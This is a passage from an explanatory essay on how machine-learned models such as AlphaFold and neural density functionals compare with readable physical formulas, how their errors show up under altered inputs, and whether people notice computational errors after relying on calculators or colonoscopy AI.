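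The best prediction programs used structures that experimenters had already determined. Rosetta, from David Baker's laboratory in Seattle, took short fragments of known structures, assembled them to match a new sequence and scored the result with an energy function. Balasco, Esposito and Vitagliano (2025), in *Structural Biology in the AlphaFold Era*, write that Rosetta was reliable in several cases, while prediction from energy alone had "extremely limited" success.

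A protein's relatives in other species provided another clue to its structure. Suppose a positively charged residue touches a negatively charged one. If a mutation reverses the first charge, the protein may become unstable, and the species that survive are often those in which the second charge has also reversed. Over millions of years, touching residues therefore tend to change together, even when they are far apart along the chain. *Combined approaches from physics, statistics, and computer science* reports that adding contacts inferred this way to a physical simulation led to accurate predictions of the structures of small proteins.

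### How AlphaFold gets from a sequence to a shape

Since 1994, teams have tested their methods every two years in a competition called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction). The organisers release the sequences of proteins whose structures experimenters have determined but not published, and assessors compare the predictions with the experimental results. This makes CASP a blind prediction test. The first version of AlphaFold won clearly in 2018. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, describe the second, which works in five steps:

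1. The user enters a sequence of residues.
2. The program searches databases for related sequences, mostly from other species, and lines them up so that each column contains the residues in corresponding positions. This table is the alignment.
3. A network called the Evoformer refines two tables together, the alignment and a second table with an entry for every pair of residues. If columns 12 and 80 tend to change together, the entry for that pair can shift towards "close". The network also compares residues in threes, because if 12 is close to 80 and 80 is close to 95, then 12 can't be far from 95.
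4. Another network, the structure module, turns the pair table into coordinates by moving and rotating each residue in space. The program then feeds the result back in as input and repeats the process three times.
5. The program gives each residue a confidence score from 0 to 100, its own estimate of how well the local distances will match an experiment. Users generally trust the backbone above 70 and the details above 90.

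DeepMind trained the networks on the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimental structures. Rothman (2023) points out in *Starting at Go* that the achievement rested on decades of laboratory work and earlier statistical methods. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, extended the system to DNA, RNA and small molecules. AlphaFold 3 replaces the structure module with a network that starts from random atom positions and removes the noise in stages, much as GenCast does with weather. It normally produces five candidate structures and ranks them.

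None of these versions finds the shape by minimising an energy, and the refinement steps don't correspond to stages of folding. The alignment provides much of the information. Coding agents, general AI systems that write and run programs, also depend on sequence and structure databases. In *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng and colleagues, 2026), they predicted structures reasonably well with access to these databases and much less accurately without it.

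### Predicting the shape and explaining the folding

In the 2020 competition, AlphaFold 2's best predictions had a typical backbone error of 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method's error was 2.8 ångströms. Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi recall in *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (2021) that the organisers announced that DeepMind had "solved" the protein-folding problem.

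Whether AlphaFold has solved the protein folding problem depends on how the problem is defined. Balasco and colleagues follow the biophysicist Ken Dill in dividing it into three parts: which forces favour the final shape, how the chain reaches that shape so quickly, and how to predict it from the sequence. They judge that AlphaFold comes close to solving only the third. *Decoding an Amino Acid Sequence to Extract Information on Protein Folding* similarly treats the folding process as unsolved, even if prediction is solved.

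Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood, consists of four chains, each of which holds an iron-containing group called haem. Its structure depends heavily on the haem and on the chains being together. Yet AlphaFold gives a single chain without haem the same shape as it has in the complete molecule. Balasco and colleagues argue that AlphaFold has succeeded partly because it does not account for whether a structure is stable. Many of the roughly 200 million structures in its public database would probably fall apart if the chain were alone in water, but they are close to the shapes that the chains have in living cells.

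The older theory is still useful after AlphaFold because its formula estimates folding time, which AlphaFold doesn't predict. AlphaFold's predicted structures can also provide the contacts that the improved formula needs. Ivankov and Finkelstein report that learned models of folding speed have correlations with experiment of between 0.74 and 0.99, but they note that nobody can translate these models directly into a physical account of folding. There are also few data to train them on. A recent set contained 141 proteins, according to *Improving the Reliability of Protein Folding Rate Predictions*, whereas experimenters have determined about 200,000 structures.

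### Removing the binding site

People who know why a molecule binds to a protein can predict which changes should stop the binding. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) used such predictions to test four networks that predict the structure of a protein together with a molecule bound to it: AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. The main example was CDK2, an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. ATP is negatively charged, and positively charged residues in a pocket of the enzyme help hold it.

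They replaced all 11 residues whose side chains touch ATP, in three different ways, and ran the networks on the altered sequences. They also ran physical simulations with a force field to estimate how often ATP would stay bound:

| Change to the 11 residues | ATP bound in the simulation | Where the networks put ATP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | In the pocket, 0.2 to 2.2 ångströms from the experimental position |
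| All replaced by glycine, which has almost no side chain | 42% | In the same position, in all four |
| All replaced by phenylalanine, which is bulky and avoids water | 0% | In or near the pocket, with overlapping atoms in several predictions |
| Each replaced by a residue of opposite character | 0% | In the pocket, again with overlapping atoms in several |

The glycine result is weak evidence against the networks. ATP can still touch the protein's backbone, and simulated binding fell only from 61% to 42%, so leaving ATP in the pocket may be right. The other two results are clear errors. The results were similar for MEK1, an enzyme that was not in the training data, except that RoseTTAFold All-Atom failed even on the unaltered version.

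Masters and colleagues then made the same changes to 285 other complexes and ran AlphaFold 3 on them. More than half of the bound molecules that it had placed correctly stayed within 2 ångströms of their original position. Among predictions with confidence above 80, between 42% and 52% kept that position, depending on the change, compared with 78% when nothing was changed. Confidence was therefore little help in finding the errors. But nobody simulated these 285 complexes or made the altered proteins, so some of the molecules may still bind, especially in the glycine version.

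In another test, they left the protein unchanged and added methyl groups to the glucose, which prevent it from forming some of its bonds with the protein. With one methyl group, Chai-1 moved the glucose out of the pocket, while the other networks hardly changed their predictions. Masters and colleagues describe Chai-1's response as expected. In their own simulation, though, glucose with one methyl group stayed bound 81% of the time, and binding fell to 6% only with two. On that evidence, Chai-1 moved the glucose too early, and the other three were right to leave it mostly in place after one methyl group. As more groups were added, AlphaFold 3 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom gradually moved the glucose out, though not far, and Boltz-1 was the slowest to respond.

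The alignment may explain much of this. After 11 residues change, a database search will probably return the same relatives as before, so most of the input still describes a protein that binds ATP.

### Damaging 200 proteins

Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026), in *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, altered 200 whole proteins in a similar way. Half were single chains and half were complexes of several chains. They replaced 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 70% of the residues, choosing replacements likely to do the most harm, such as a large residue that attracts water in place of a small one that avoids it, and concentrating them near the middle of the chain. They compared AlphaFold 3's prediction for each altered sequence with its prediction for the original.

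They measured similarity by the TM-score, which runs from 0 to 1. Two structures that score above 0.5 usually have the same overall fold. On average, single chains stayed above 0.5 with 40% of their residues altered, and most also kept their fold after losing 10% of their residues. Complexes changed sooner, and with 20% of residues altered, about half of the contact surfaces between chains no longer matched the original prediction.

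Feldman and colleagues describe the predicted structures as "invariant", which is too strong. A score of 0.5 is a low threshold, and one of the structures they use to illustrate the preserved fold scored 0.57. Atomic packing also degraded faster than the overall fold.

The main limitation is that Feldman and colleagues measured similarity against AlphaFold's first prediction. A high score means that the prediction hardly changed, which is an error only if the real protein would have changed. They found a similar trend when they repeated the comparison with experimental structures, but those were structures of the unaltered proteins, and nobody made the altered ones. Natural proteins can share a fold even when most of their residues differ, so a large number of changes is weak evidence by itself that the structure would change. Feldman and colleagues reply that evolution has removed the harmful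 changes from natural relatives, whereas they selected harmful ones on purpose. This is convincing for the heavily altered sequences, though it remains a prediction about what an experiment would show.

They also tested 15 proteins that can switch between two folds. When they mutated the positions known to control the switch, AlphaFold 3 mostly still predicted the original fold. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because they chose the mutations to be harmful and don't report that these mutations cause a switch, so the correct fold is unknown here too.

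A smaller test by Balasco and colleagues does draw on experimental data. Other researchers had changed every residue of a small protein, Gβ1, one at a time, and found that some changes made it too unstable to study. Balasco and colleagues combined up to eight of these destabilizing changes in one sequence, and AlphaFold still predicted a structure like the natural one.

The training data are one plausible reason. The Protein Data Bank consists almost entirely of proteins stable enough for experimenters to study, so AlphaFold had hardly any examples of chains that fail to fold. In effect, it predicts the shape a sequence would have if it folded. Feldman and colleagues suggest that the alignment also masks the effect of the alterations. They checked whether reusing the original alignments had caused the result, but building new ones from the altered sequences made the predictions slightly less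 sensitive to the changes. Predictions from ESMFold, a Meta network that works without an alignment, changed much more when 20% to 40% of residues were altered. But ESMFold is less accurate on ordinary proteins, and nobody knows whether its changed predictions were right.

The networks may still have learned some physics. *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (Hasyim, 2026) introduced a way to sample the rare outputs of Boltz-2, which produces a different structure each time it runs, and to estimate how often they occur. The network produced physically reasonable movements, including a half-open form of one protein that was far from anything in the training data, but it favoured the forms seen in crystals too strongly. Hasyim concluded that it had both learned some physics and memorised examples. Other work, such as *AlphaInterp*, studies what AlphaFold 3 represents internally.

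### How far to trust the confidence score

Even if a network can't predict that a chain will not fold, a low confidence score could still warn users. AlphaFold 3's overall score runs up to 1, and users often treat 0.6 as the threshold for a confident prediction. In Feldman and colleagues' test, the mean score was 0.73 with 5% of residues altered and 0.62 with 20% altered, and fell below the threshold only at 40%. The score was more sensitive to deletions, falling to 0.48 when the chain lost a tenth of its residues. The score did drop as proteins were damaged, but not enough to warn users about many of the altered ones.

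They also checked whether the score identifies the best of five candidate structures, judged against experiment, for 100 proteins unlike any in the training data. AlphaFold 3 picked the best one about 25% of the time and AlphaFold 2 at most 35%, compared with 20% for random choice. A wrong choice usually made little difference because the candidates were almost the same. It lowered the TM-score by 0.01 or 0.02 on average, and by 0.17 at worst. The score was better at separating well-predicted proteins from badly predicted ones, which is more useful. Its correlation with accuracy was 0.59 for AlphaFold 3 on single chains and 0.72 on complexes.

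Feldman and colleagues also found that confidence was higher when the training data contained a structure similar to the right answer. They think this suggests that the score partly measures familiarity. It may, but the networks are probably also more accurate on familiar structures, in which case a score that measured only accuracy would show the same pattern. To separate the two explanations, they would have to compare confidence on familiar and unfamiliar structures that AlphaFold predicted equally well.

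Part of the problem is how people read the score. In *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality*, Sagadinov, Viliuga and Elofsson (2026) point out that the scores rank predictions of complexes well but were never meant as probabilities. Without retraining AlphaFold, they converted the scores into the probability that a predicted contact surface reaches a chosen standard. Weather services correct their ensembles similarly, but they can check the correction against new weather every day. Researchers can't check a calibration for heavily altered proteins until those proteins have been made.

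Specialised methods are now used to choose between candidate structures. Mao and Yang (2026) report for the Xinhua news agency, in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, that a Chinese team came first in several categories of the latest CASP. Its system runs several prediction engines in parallel, then evaluates their structures and selects among them. The team also came first in tasks that involved estimating how accurate a model is.

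### Where the errors matter

Most biologists work with natural proteins, as the blind tests did. Before AlphaFold, experimental structures covered only 17% of the residues in human proteins (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*). Balasco and colleagues cite DeepMind's figure of 2 million users. Laboratory work has confirmed some predictions. Krokidis, Koumadorakis and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaFold3*, describe a group that used AlphaFold 3 to find short stretches of protein that bind to LC3, part of the cell's recycling system, and then confirmed them with electron microscopy and biochemical tests.

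AlphaFold 3 has also outperformed physics-based methods at predicting how small molecules bind to proteins. Masters and colleagues report that, on a standard set of natural complexes, it placed over 93% of small molecules within 2 ångströms of the correct position when given the binding site. AutoDock Vina, a widely used physics-based program, placed about 60% that accurately.

The errors matter more to people who work with altered or unfamiliar proteins. Protein designers often use a structure predictor to judge their designs, but *The physical foundation beneath protein generative modeling* (2026) reports that scores derived from predictions often rank failed designs highly. Some networks also predict how tightly a molecule binds, which matters in drug development. *MIRAGE* (2026) found that their accuracy rose with the number of known examples from the same protein family, and that simpler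 methods did better for new families.

Masters and colleagues recommend checking important predictions with physical simulations, and starting with quicker tests such as counting overlapping atoms. A program that counted overlaps would have flagged several of the predictions with phenylalanine in the pocket. It would have missed the networks' mistakes in another experiment, which replaced ATP's negatively charged tail with positively charged groups. All four networks left the molecule in place when it had a single positive charge, although it never stayed there in the simulations. None of the atoms overlapped, so a user could have spotted the error only by knowing that the pocket is also positively charged.

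## Quantum chemistry: the dispute over fitted density functionals

In quantum chemistry, the dispute is over one readable formula, a single term inside a simulation. A 2017 test suggested that theorists who fitted this term to data instead of deriving it sometimes got better energies but a worse description of the electrons.

### The unknown term

To predict whether a reaction will run, chemists compare the energies of the molecules before and after it. They also need the energy of the arrangement in between, which sets the barrier the reaction has to cross. Breaking a bond between two carbon atoms typically takes about 85 kilocalories per mole, but at room temperature an error of only 1.4 kilocalories per mole in the barrier changes the predicted speed of the reaction tenfold. Chemists aim for errors below 1 kilocalorie per mole, which they call chemical accuracy.

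Quantum mechanics supplies an equation for the energy, but the cost of solving it grows exponentially with the number of electrons. Density functional theory works instead with the electron density, ρ, the number of electrons per unit of volume at each point. In 1964 Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved that the density of a molecule in its lowest-energy state determines its energy. A rule that takes a whole density and returns one number is called a functional. Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham split the energy into parts the following year:

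E = T + E_nuc + E_rep + E_xc

T is the kinetic energy the electrons would have if they moved independently. E_nuc is the energy from forces involving the nuclei, and E_rep is the energy from repulsion within the electron cloud, treated as smooth. E_xc, the exchange-correlation functional, corrects for everything else, mainly the way electrons avoid one another. It is the only part chemists have to approximate.

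A program starts from a guessed density, calculates the forces on the electrons, solves for their motion, and gets a new density. It repeats this until the density stops changing, which gives the density with the lowest energy according to the chosen functional. A flawed functional can therefore assign the wrong energy to a density, lead the program to the wrong density, or both. More than 30,000 papers a year use the method, according to *Quantifying Density Errors in DFT* (Sim, Song and Burke, 2018).

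### Deriving the term or fitting it

The oldest approximation to the exchange part is short:

E_x = −0.93 × ∫ (ρ↑^(4/3) + ρ↓^(4/3)) dr

The arrows stand for electrons of the two spins, and the integral adds up contributions from every point in space. One can check the power of 4/3 by imagining the electron cloud squeezed to half its width in every direction. All the distances halve, so the exchange energy must double, because it varies as one over distance. The density is now eight times higher in an eighth of the volume, so a power of 4/3 multiplies the integral by 8^(4/3) ÷ 8 = 2, as required, while a power of 5/3 would multiply it by 4.

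Theorists call a requirement like this an exact constraint. Another comes from the hydrogen atom. Its single electron cannot repel itself, so the exchange energy has to cancel the self-repulsion calculated for the electron's charge cloud, which is 196 kilocalories per mole. The formula gives 168. The matching formula for correlation gives 14 where the right answer is zero. This error happens to offset half of the shortfall, so errors can cancel in derived functionals as well as in fitted ones.

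In 1996 John Perdew, Kieron Burke and Matthias Ernzerhof published a better functional, PBE, which multiplies the expression inside the integral by

F(s) = 1 + κ − κ / (1 + μs²/κ)

where s measures how steeply the density changes. Where the density is uniform, F is 1 and the old formula returns. However large s becomes, F stays below 1.804, because the authors set κ to 0.804 to respect a proven limit on how low the energy can go. They fitted neither constant to molecules. SCAN, from 2015, satisfies all 17 exact constraints known for functionals of its type.

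Other theorists choose a flexible expression and adjust its parameters until it reproduces known energies. The best-known examples are the Minnesota functionals from Donald Truhlar's group, such as M06, M11 and MN15, some of which have dozens of parameters. They often predict reaction energies better than PBE, but most of their parameters have no clear physical justification.

### Testing 128 functionals on densities

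A fitted functional should do well on energies because its developers adjusted it to match them. The density is a more independent test. The exact functional would give both correctly, since its energy is lowest at the true density.

Medvedev, Bushmarinov and colleagues (2017), in *Density functional theory is straying from the path toward the exact functional*, compared the densities from 128 functionals. They used neutral beryllium and neon, along with 12 ions of the elements from boron to neon with only two or four electrons. These systems are small enough for coupled cluster, a method that needs far more computation, to supply nearly exact reference densities. They measured each functional's typical difference from the reference in the density, its gradient (how steeply it changes) and its Laplacian (how sharply it curves), at points running outwards from the nucleus. They then divided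 each difference by the average functional's error and ranked functionals largely by their worst result.

Calculated electron densities improved until the early 2000s and then got worse, although the newer functionals predicted energies better. Medvedev and colleagues blamed functionals that gave up physical constraints for flexibility in fitting. *Electron density errors and density-driven exchange-correlation energy errors* (Mezei, Csonka and Kállay, 2017) explains how this can happen. An overfitted expression can oscillate between the data points, and these oscillations affect the forces on the electrons and therefore the density.

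### A right energy from two wrong parts

*A conundrum for density functional theory* (2017), a commentary in the same issue of *Science*, says in its subtitle that such studies may get "the right results for the wrong reasons". Sim and colleagues make this precise by splitting the error in an energy into two parts. The functional error is the error the approximate functional would make on the exact density. The density-driven error is the rest, which arises because the calculation uses a different density.

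A hydrogen atom releases about 17 kilocalories per mole when it gains a second electron. PBE gets this energy wrong by 6.5, while PBE0, a variant of PBE that mixes in some exchange calculated directly from the electrons' orbitals, is off by only 0.6. A chemist who checked only the energy would conclude that PBE0 is ten times better. But PBE0's total error is small because its functional error of −5.0, the error it makes on the exact density, nearly cancels its density-driven error of 5.5. PBE has a functional error of 1.5 and a density-driven error of 5.0, so it is the better functional on the exact density.

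The same thing seems to happen in reactions. Sim and colleagues list errors in the energy barrier for a hydrogen atom taking the oxygen from nitrous oxide (N₂O). They calculated each energy twice, once with the functional's own density and once with the density from Hartree–Fock, an older method in which an electron does not repel itself. They argue that the Hartree–Fock density is usually more accurate for barriers.

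| Functional | Error on its own density (kcal/mol) | Error on the Hartree–Fock density (kcal/mol) |
|---|---|---|
| PBE (derived) | −8.0 | 3.5 |
| B3LYP (three fitted parameters) | −6.6 | 2.8 |
| M06 (heavily fitted) | 0.3 | 11 |
| MN15 (heavily fitted) | −2.3 | 7.0 |

If the Hartree–Fock density is a fair stand-in for the exact one, M06 appears almost perfect only because two errors of about 11 cancel. PBE's density causes about as much error, but PBE's functional error is smaller. Across the five barriers in the paper, switching to the Hartree–Fock density reduced PBE's error every time, while the errors of M06 and MN15 each grew in four. This is what one would expect if fitting had adjusted M06 and MN15 to compensate for errors in their own densities. Parameters fitted to option prices compensated for a formula's errors in the same way.

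Cancellation does no harm as long as both errors keep the same size, but they may not in a new molecule. Sim and colleagues propose a warning test that doesn't require knowing the correct answer. A chemist evaluates the same functional on the Hartree–Fock density and on the density from the oldest approximation. If the two energies differ by more than 2 kilocalories per mole, the result depends heavily on the density and is suspect. When PBE was used to calculate the energy difference between two states of an iron complex, the two results differed by 44 kilocalories per mole. PBE's error was 48 on its own density and 3.7 on the Hartree–Fock density.

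### The replies

Many chemists thought Medvedev and colleagues had claimed too much. Lehtola (2017), in *interesting article in Science on DFT*, a post to a chemists' mailing list, suggested a less striking title, saying roughly that Minnesota functionals get the densities of small systems wrong. Kepp (2017), in *Comment on "Density functional theory is straying from the path toward the exact functional"*, counted nine functionals that had gone astray, almost all from one research group in 2011 and 2012. The two newest in the sample, both from 2015, had not. This objection succeeds, because the test showed a fault in one family of functionals and did not establish a trend for the field.

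Kepp also objected to the choice of systems. Ten of the 14 carry charges between +3 and +8, which do not occur in ordinary chemistry, and their electrons are packed unusually tightly. That makes the test less useful for choosing a functional for organic molecules. But the exact functional is the same for every system, so an ion is a fair place to look for faults. According to Mezei and colleagues, Medvedev and colleagues replied along these lines, saying they had chosen the atoms to expose internal problems.

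Mezei and colleagues repeated the test on ten small molecules, including water, carbon monoxide and nitrogen, with more accurate reference densities. They also used average errors instead of worst cases, which had given a lot of weight to single systems. In one worst-case measure, the Laplacian of Ne⁸⁺ alone determined the scores of 8 of the 25 methods they studied. Some rankings changed, and the fitted functional M06-L was now clearly better than the oldest approximation instead of similar to it. Still, the best performer of each type was a derived functional, and the team concluded that the "main message still holds".

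Sim and colleagues raised a more basic objection, that any score for a density is arbitrary. M11's density for helium happens to equal the exact density at six distances from the nucleus, so M11 would get a perfect score if only those six were used. The logic is sound, but nobody would choose those distances without already knowing that the densities match there. More importantly, the main result holds under sensible changes to the score, like those Mezei and colleagues made.

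*Energy vs. density on paths toward more exact density functionals* (2017) tested whether the density errors affect energies. Kepp calculated energies for 12 of the ions with four very different functionals, applying each to the densities produced by the others. Swapping densities changed the energies by less than 4 kilojoules per mole, or about 1 kilocalorie. For removing two electrons from B⁺, PBE's energy was off by 18 kilojoules per mole, and using another functional's density changed it by only 0.8.

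Kepp's result weakens the 2017 paper in one respect. If the density errors in these ions hardly affect the energy, they can't be cancelling anything there. They show instead that the functional responds wrongly to changes in density, and the evidence for cancellation has to come from systems such as the barriers above. Even in those systems, Sim and colleagues found no sign that fitted functionals have larger density-driven errors. But in their figures the fitted functionals differ in how closely the other error offsets the density-driven one, which the size of either error alone doesn't show. They allow that such functionals may be trading one error against the other. Kepp, too, accepted that the pattern might indicate overfitting, in which case a functional's energies would be accurate only within the range of the data it was fitted to.

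### Neural-network functionals

Microsoft's Skala keeps the 4/3 formula but replaces PBE's factor F with the output of a neural network with 385,217 parameters. In *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*, Luise, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained the current version, Skala 1.1, on about 400,000 accurate energy differences. Its weighted error on GMTKN55, the standard collection of test energies, is 2.8 kilocalories per mole. The best conventional functional in their comparison had an error of 3.2 and required several times as much computation, while r²SCAN, a revised SCAN, had an error of 7.25.

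Luise and colleagues built a few exact constraints into Skala's network, including the rule for squeezing a dense electron cloud and the limit that fixes PBE's κ. The network satisfies these whatever else it learns, so checking them can't reveal a mistake. They therefore tested a constraint they had left out, which is that correlation should raise electrons' kinetic energy because electrons speed up to avoid one another. A version trained only on the energies needed to pull molecules apart mostly broke this rule, while the version trained on all the data obeyed it in the several atoms they tried. This is a useful check on the formula, though they note that the rule doesn't strictly apply to functionals of Skala's kind.

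The 2017 dispute also influenced Skala's training. Most of the training paired accurate energies with densities from B3LYP, an approximate functional, so Skala could have learned to compensate for B3LYP's errors. The final stage used Skala's own densities, and its developers monitored the dipole moments of 151 molecules and atoms, which measure how far apart the centres of positive and negative charge are. Energies and dipoles improved together. Skala's typical dipole error was 4.4%, compared with 5.2% for the best conventional functional and 7.1% for B3LYP.

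But a dipole moment tests only part of the density, since a lone closed-shell atom has a dipole of zero however wrong its density is near the nucleus. In *ROSE*, Kulaev, Ryabov and colleagues (2026) ran the 2017 kind of test on neural functionals. Skala 1.0, DeepMind's DM21 and their own functional, ROSE, were about as accurate as r²SCAN. Skala 1.1 was substantially less accurate, and for four of the ions, C⁴⁺, N⁵⁺, O⁶⁺ and F⁷⁺, the calculation never settled on a density. Yet Skala's error on GMTKN55 had fallen from 3.9 to 2.8 between the two versions. So the pattern Medvedev and colleagues reported has appeared again within a single functional. The old objection about exotic ions applies here too, and ROSE competes with Skala. But Kulaev and colleagues also compared both versions with laboratory measurements, and there the average error barely changed, from 2.34 to 2.30.

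ROSE adds a neural network's correction to r²SCAN, much as one option-pricing network corrects Hagan's formula. Kulaev and colleagues trained it on only about 7,600 reactions. Its error is 3.15 on GMTKN55 and averages 1.98 against the measurements. Most of the result still comes from r²SCAN, the readable functional. In three essays listed in the blog post *Sage wisdom on computational materials science* (2021), Roald Hoffmann and Jean-Paul Malrieu discuss whether chemists also need readable theory to understand their results.

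According to Kulaev and colleagues, about two-thirds of Skala's training reactions are not public, so outsiders can't easily work out where it should fail. *Native implementation of the machine-learned Skala exchange-correlation functional in CP2K* (2026) points out that the training data contained molecules and atoms but no crystals, so using Skala on solids is an extrapolation that still needs testing. *Functional and Density-Driven Errors in Density Functional Theory* (2026) reports that for solids, 1990s functionals of PBE's type often beat more elaborate recent ones on both energies and densities.

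## Whether people still notice errors after handing over the calculation

A warning test like the one for density functionals helps only a chemist who runs it. People may miss a machine's errors because they don't check its calculations, even though they could. The Sleipner designers could have worked out the shear force by hand, but apparently never did for the wall that failed. People may also lose the ability to check through lack of practice (deskilling). Or they may have no formula to check against, like a biologist who receives the predicted shape of an altered protein.

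Each cause needs a different remedy. A manager can reward people for checking, and regular practice can preserve the ability to check, but neither helps someone who has no formula to check against, and a formula doesn't help someone who doesn't check. Only the lack of a formula follows directly from replacing readable approximations with simulations and networks, so it matters which cause a study measures.

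### Calculators that gave wrong answers

Reys, Bestgen, Rybolt and Wyatt (1980) told students and adults who were good at estimating to check their estimates on a calculator wired to give wrong answers. According to Craghead (1991), in *An Investigation into the Effect of Motivation on Learning Computational Estimation*, these people usually accepted the wrong answer and assumed that their own estimate was at fault.

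Glasgow and Reys used the method again in *The authority of the calculator in the minds of college students* (1998). LaCour, Cantú and Davis give the fullest account in *When calculators lie* (2019). They ran three experiments on undergraduates, telling the students they were trying out a tutoring program and giving them arithmetic problems with an on-screen calculator.

In the first experiment, the calculator worked properly for half of the 240 students. For the other half, it added 15% to the answers to two of the six problems. Some students saw plain arithmetic, such as 1,994 minus 1,942, while others saw the same calculations as word problems, such as how old a grandmother born in 1942 was in 1994. Some students also had to wait four seconds for each answer.

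LaCour and colleagues counted a student as suspicious on a problem if the student entered the right answer after seeing the calculator's wrong one or typed the whole sum again. They combined the two behaviors, so there is no separate rate for each. Students who retyped the sum and then accepted the same wrong answer still counted, so the figures are a generous measure of how often students noticed errors. In the second and third experiments, the calculator's answers were 120% too high, and the answers to two new problems had the wrong sign or an impossible size. The third experiment also offered the best performers a chance to win a $5 gift card.

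| Problem | Right answer | Calculator's answer | Calculator users who overrode or rechecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,994 − 1,942 | 52 | 60 | 21% |
| 6,766 ÷ 12 | 563.83 | 648 | 7% |
| 1,994 − 1,942 | 52 | 114 | 61%, and 55% with the prize |
| 6,766 ÷ 12 | 563.83 | about 1,240 | 15%, and 30% with the prize |
| −9 × −7 | 63 | −63 | 58%, and 39% with the prize |
| 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.45 | 3.45 | 26%, and 38% with the prize |

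LaCour and colleagues print 38% for the division problem with the prize, but their count of 28 students out of 94 comes to 30%.

A simple check against the formula reveals all the larger errors. Twelve times 1,000 is 12,000, so 6,766 ÷ 12 can't be 1,240, and half of 0.9 can't be more than 0.9. Yet most students accepted both errors. When an on-screen box invited comments at the end, only 4 of the 120 students with the faulty calculator in the first experiment reported a suspicion there, compared with 47 of 120 in the second and 54 of 122 in the third.

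Students who scored higher on a numeracy test were more likely to notice errors in all three experiments. Putting the problem in a story helped students notice errors in the second and third experiments, where the calculator gave the grandmother's age as 114. For sums without a story, raising the error from 15% to 120% made no significant difference. The four-second delay had no effect either. Students who could win a prize did better on the mathematics questions than those in the earlier experiments, but they were no better at noticing the calculator's errors. Students who became suspicious kept using the calculator about as often as before.

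These results mainly show that people did not check the calculator's answers. The story and the bare sum need the same subtraction, so many of the students who accepted 114 on the bare sum could presumably have rejected it. But some students lacked the knowledge to spot an error. LaCour and colleagues also asked them to simplify −5.25² with a calculator that worked properly, and in the second experiment only 7 of 120 got it right. Most squared 5.25 and decided that the minus sign cancelled. Someone who believes that would not notice a calculator making the same mistake. The experiments can't show that calculators had eroded this knowledge, because nobody tested the students before they started using them. LaCour and colleagues point out that calculators are now too widespread for a controlled experiment on the question.

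Research on nurses has not settled whether people still notice errors after handing over the calculation. According to *Medication dosage calculation among nursing students*, a literature review, one study linked calculators to fewer arithmetic errors but more conceptual ones. A replication found no significant difference.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling in experts comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems now mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system at the end of 2021. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years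 of experience. From then on, the date determined whether the system was switched on.

The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before, and in 22.4% of 648 after. A gap this large would rarely arise by chance, and it remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

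But this is a comparison of two periods, and other things changed between them. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382, counting those with AI. Tired or hurried doctors might find less. Budzyń and colleagues explain that the number rose because Poland had suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The count covers only these diagnostic colonoscopies, so the doctors' total workload may have risen much less. The change in patients may be the more serious problem, since people from a waiting list may differ in ways that age and sex don't capture.

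Detection was also down on the days with AI, when doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, compared with 28.4% before the system was introduced. A change in patients or pace could explain this, because it would affect days with and without AI. So could a general loss of attention, if the AI made up for only part of it. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for the American College of Gastroenterology, notes that the study has no data on withdrawal time, which is how long the doctor spends inspecting the bowel while removing the scope. Those data would have shown directly whether doctors were looking less carefully.

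Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors probably had not lost their skill through lack of practice. They did 648 diagnostic colonoscopies without AI in the second period, not many fewer than the 795 in the first. Osmani doubts that anyone with so much experience could lose the skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused, and cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less when AI was helping them look for polyps, and another in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. Both experiments suggest that people failed to look, which is closer to not checking than to losing the ability. Snellman's forecasters seem to have had the same problem, since their scores rose within one winter once their offices were ranked.

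Other researchers use "deskilling" more broadly. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* (2026) defines it as clinicians losing abilities they already had because they practice less independently, but lists over-trust in the AI among its mechanisms. Someone who trusts the AI too much can miss things even if their skill is intact, and would need a reminder more than retraining.

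Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested how well doctors find polyps after they lose access to AI. Thirteen Norwegian doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

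| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with more than 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

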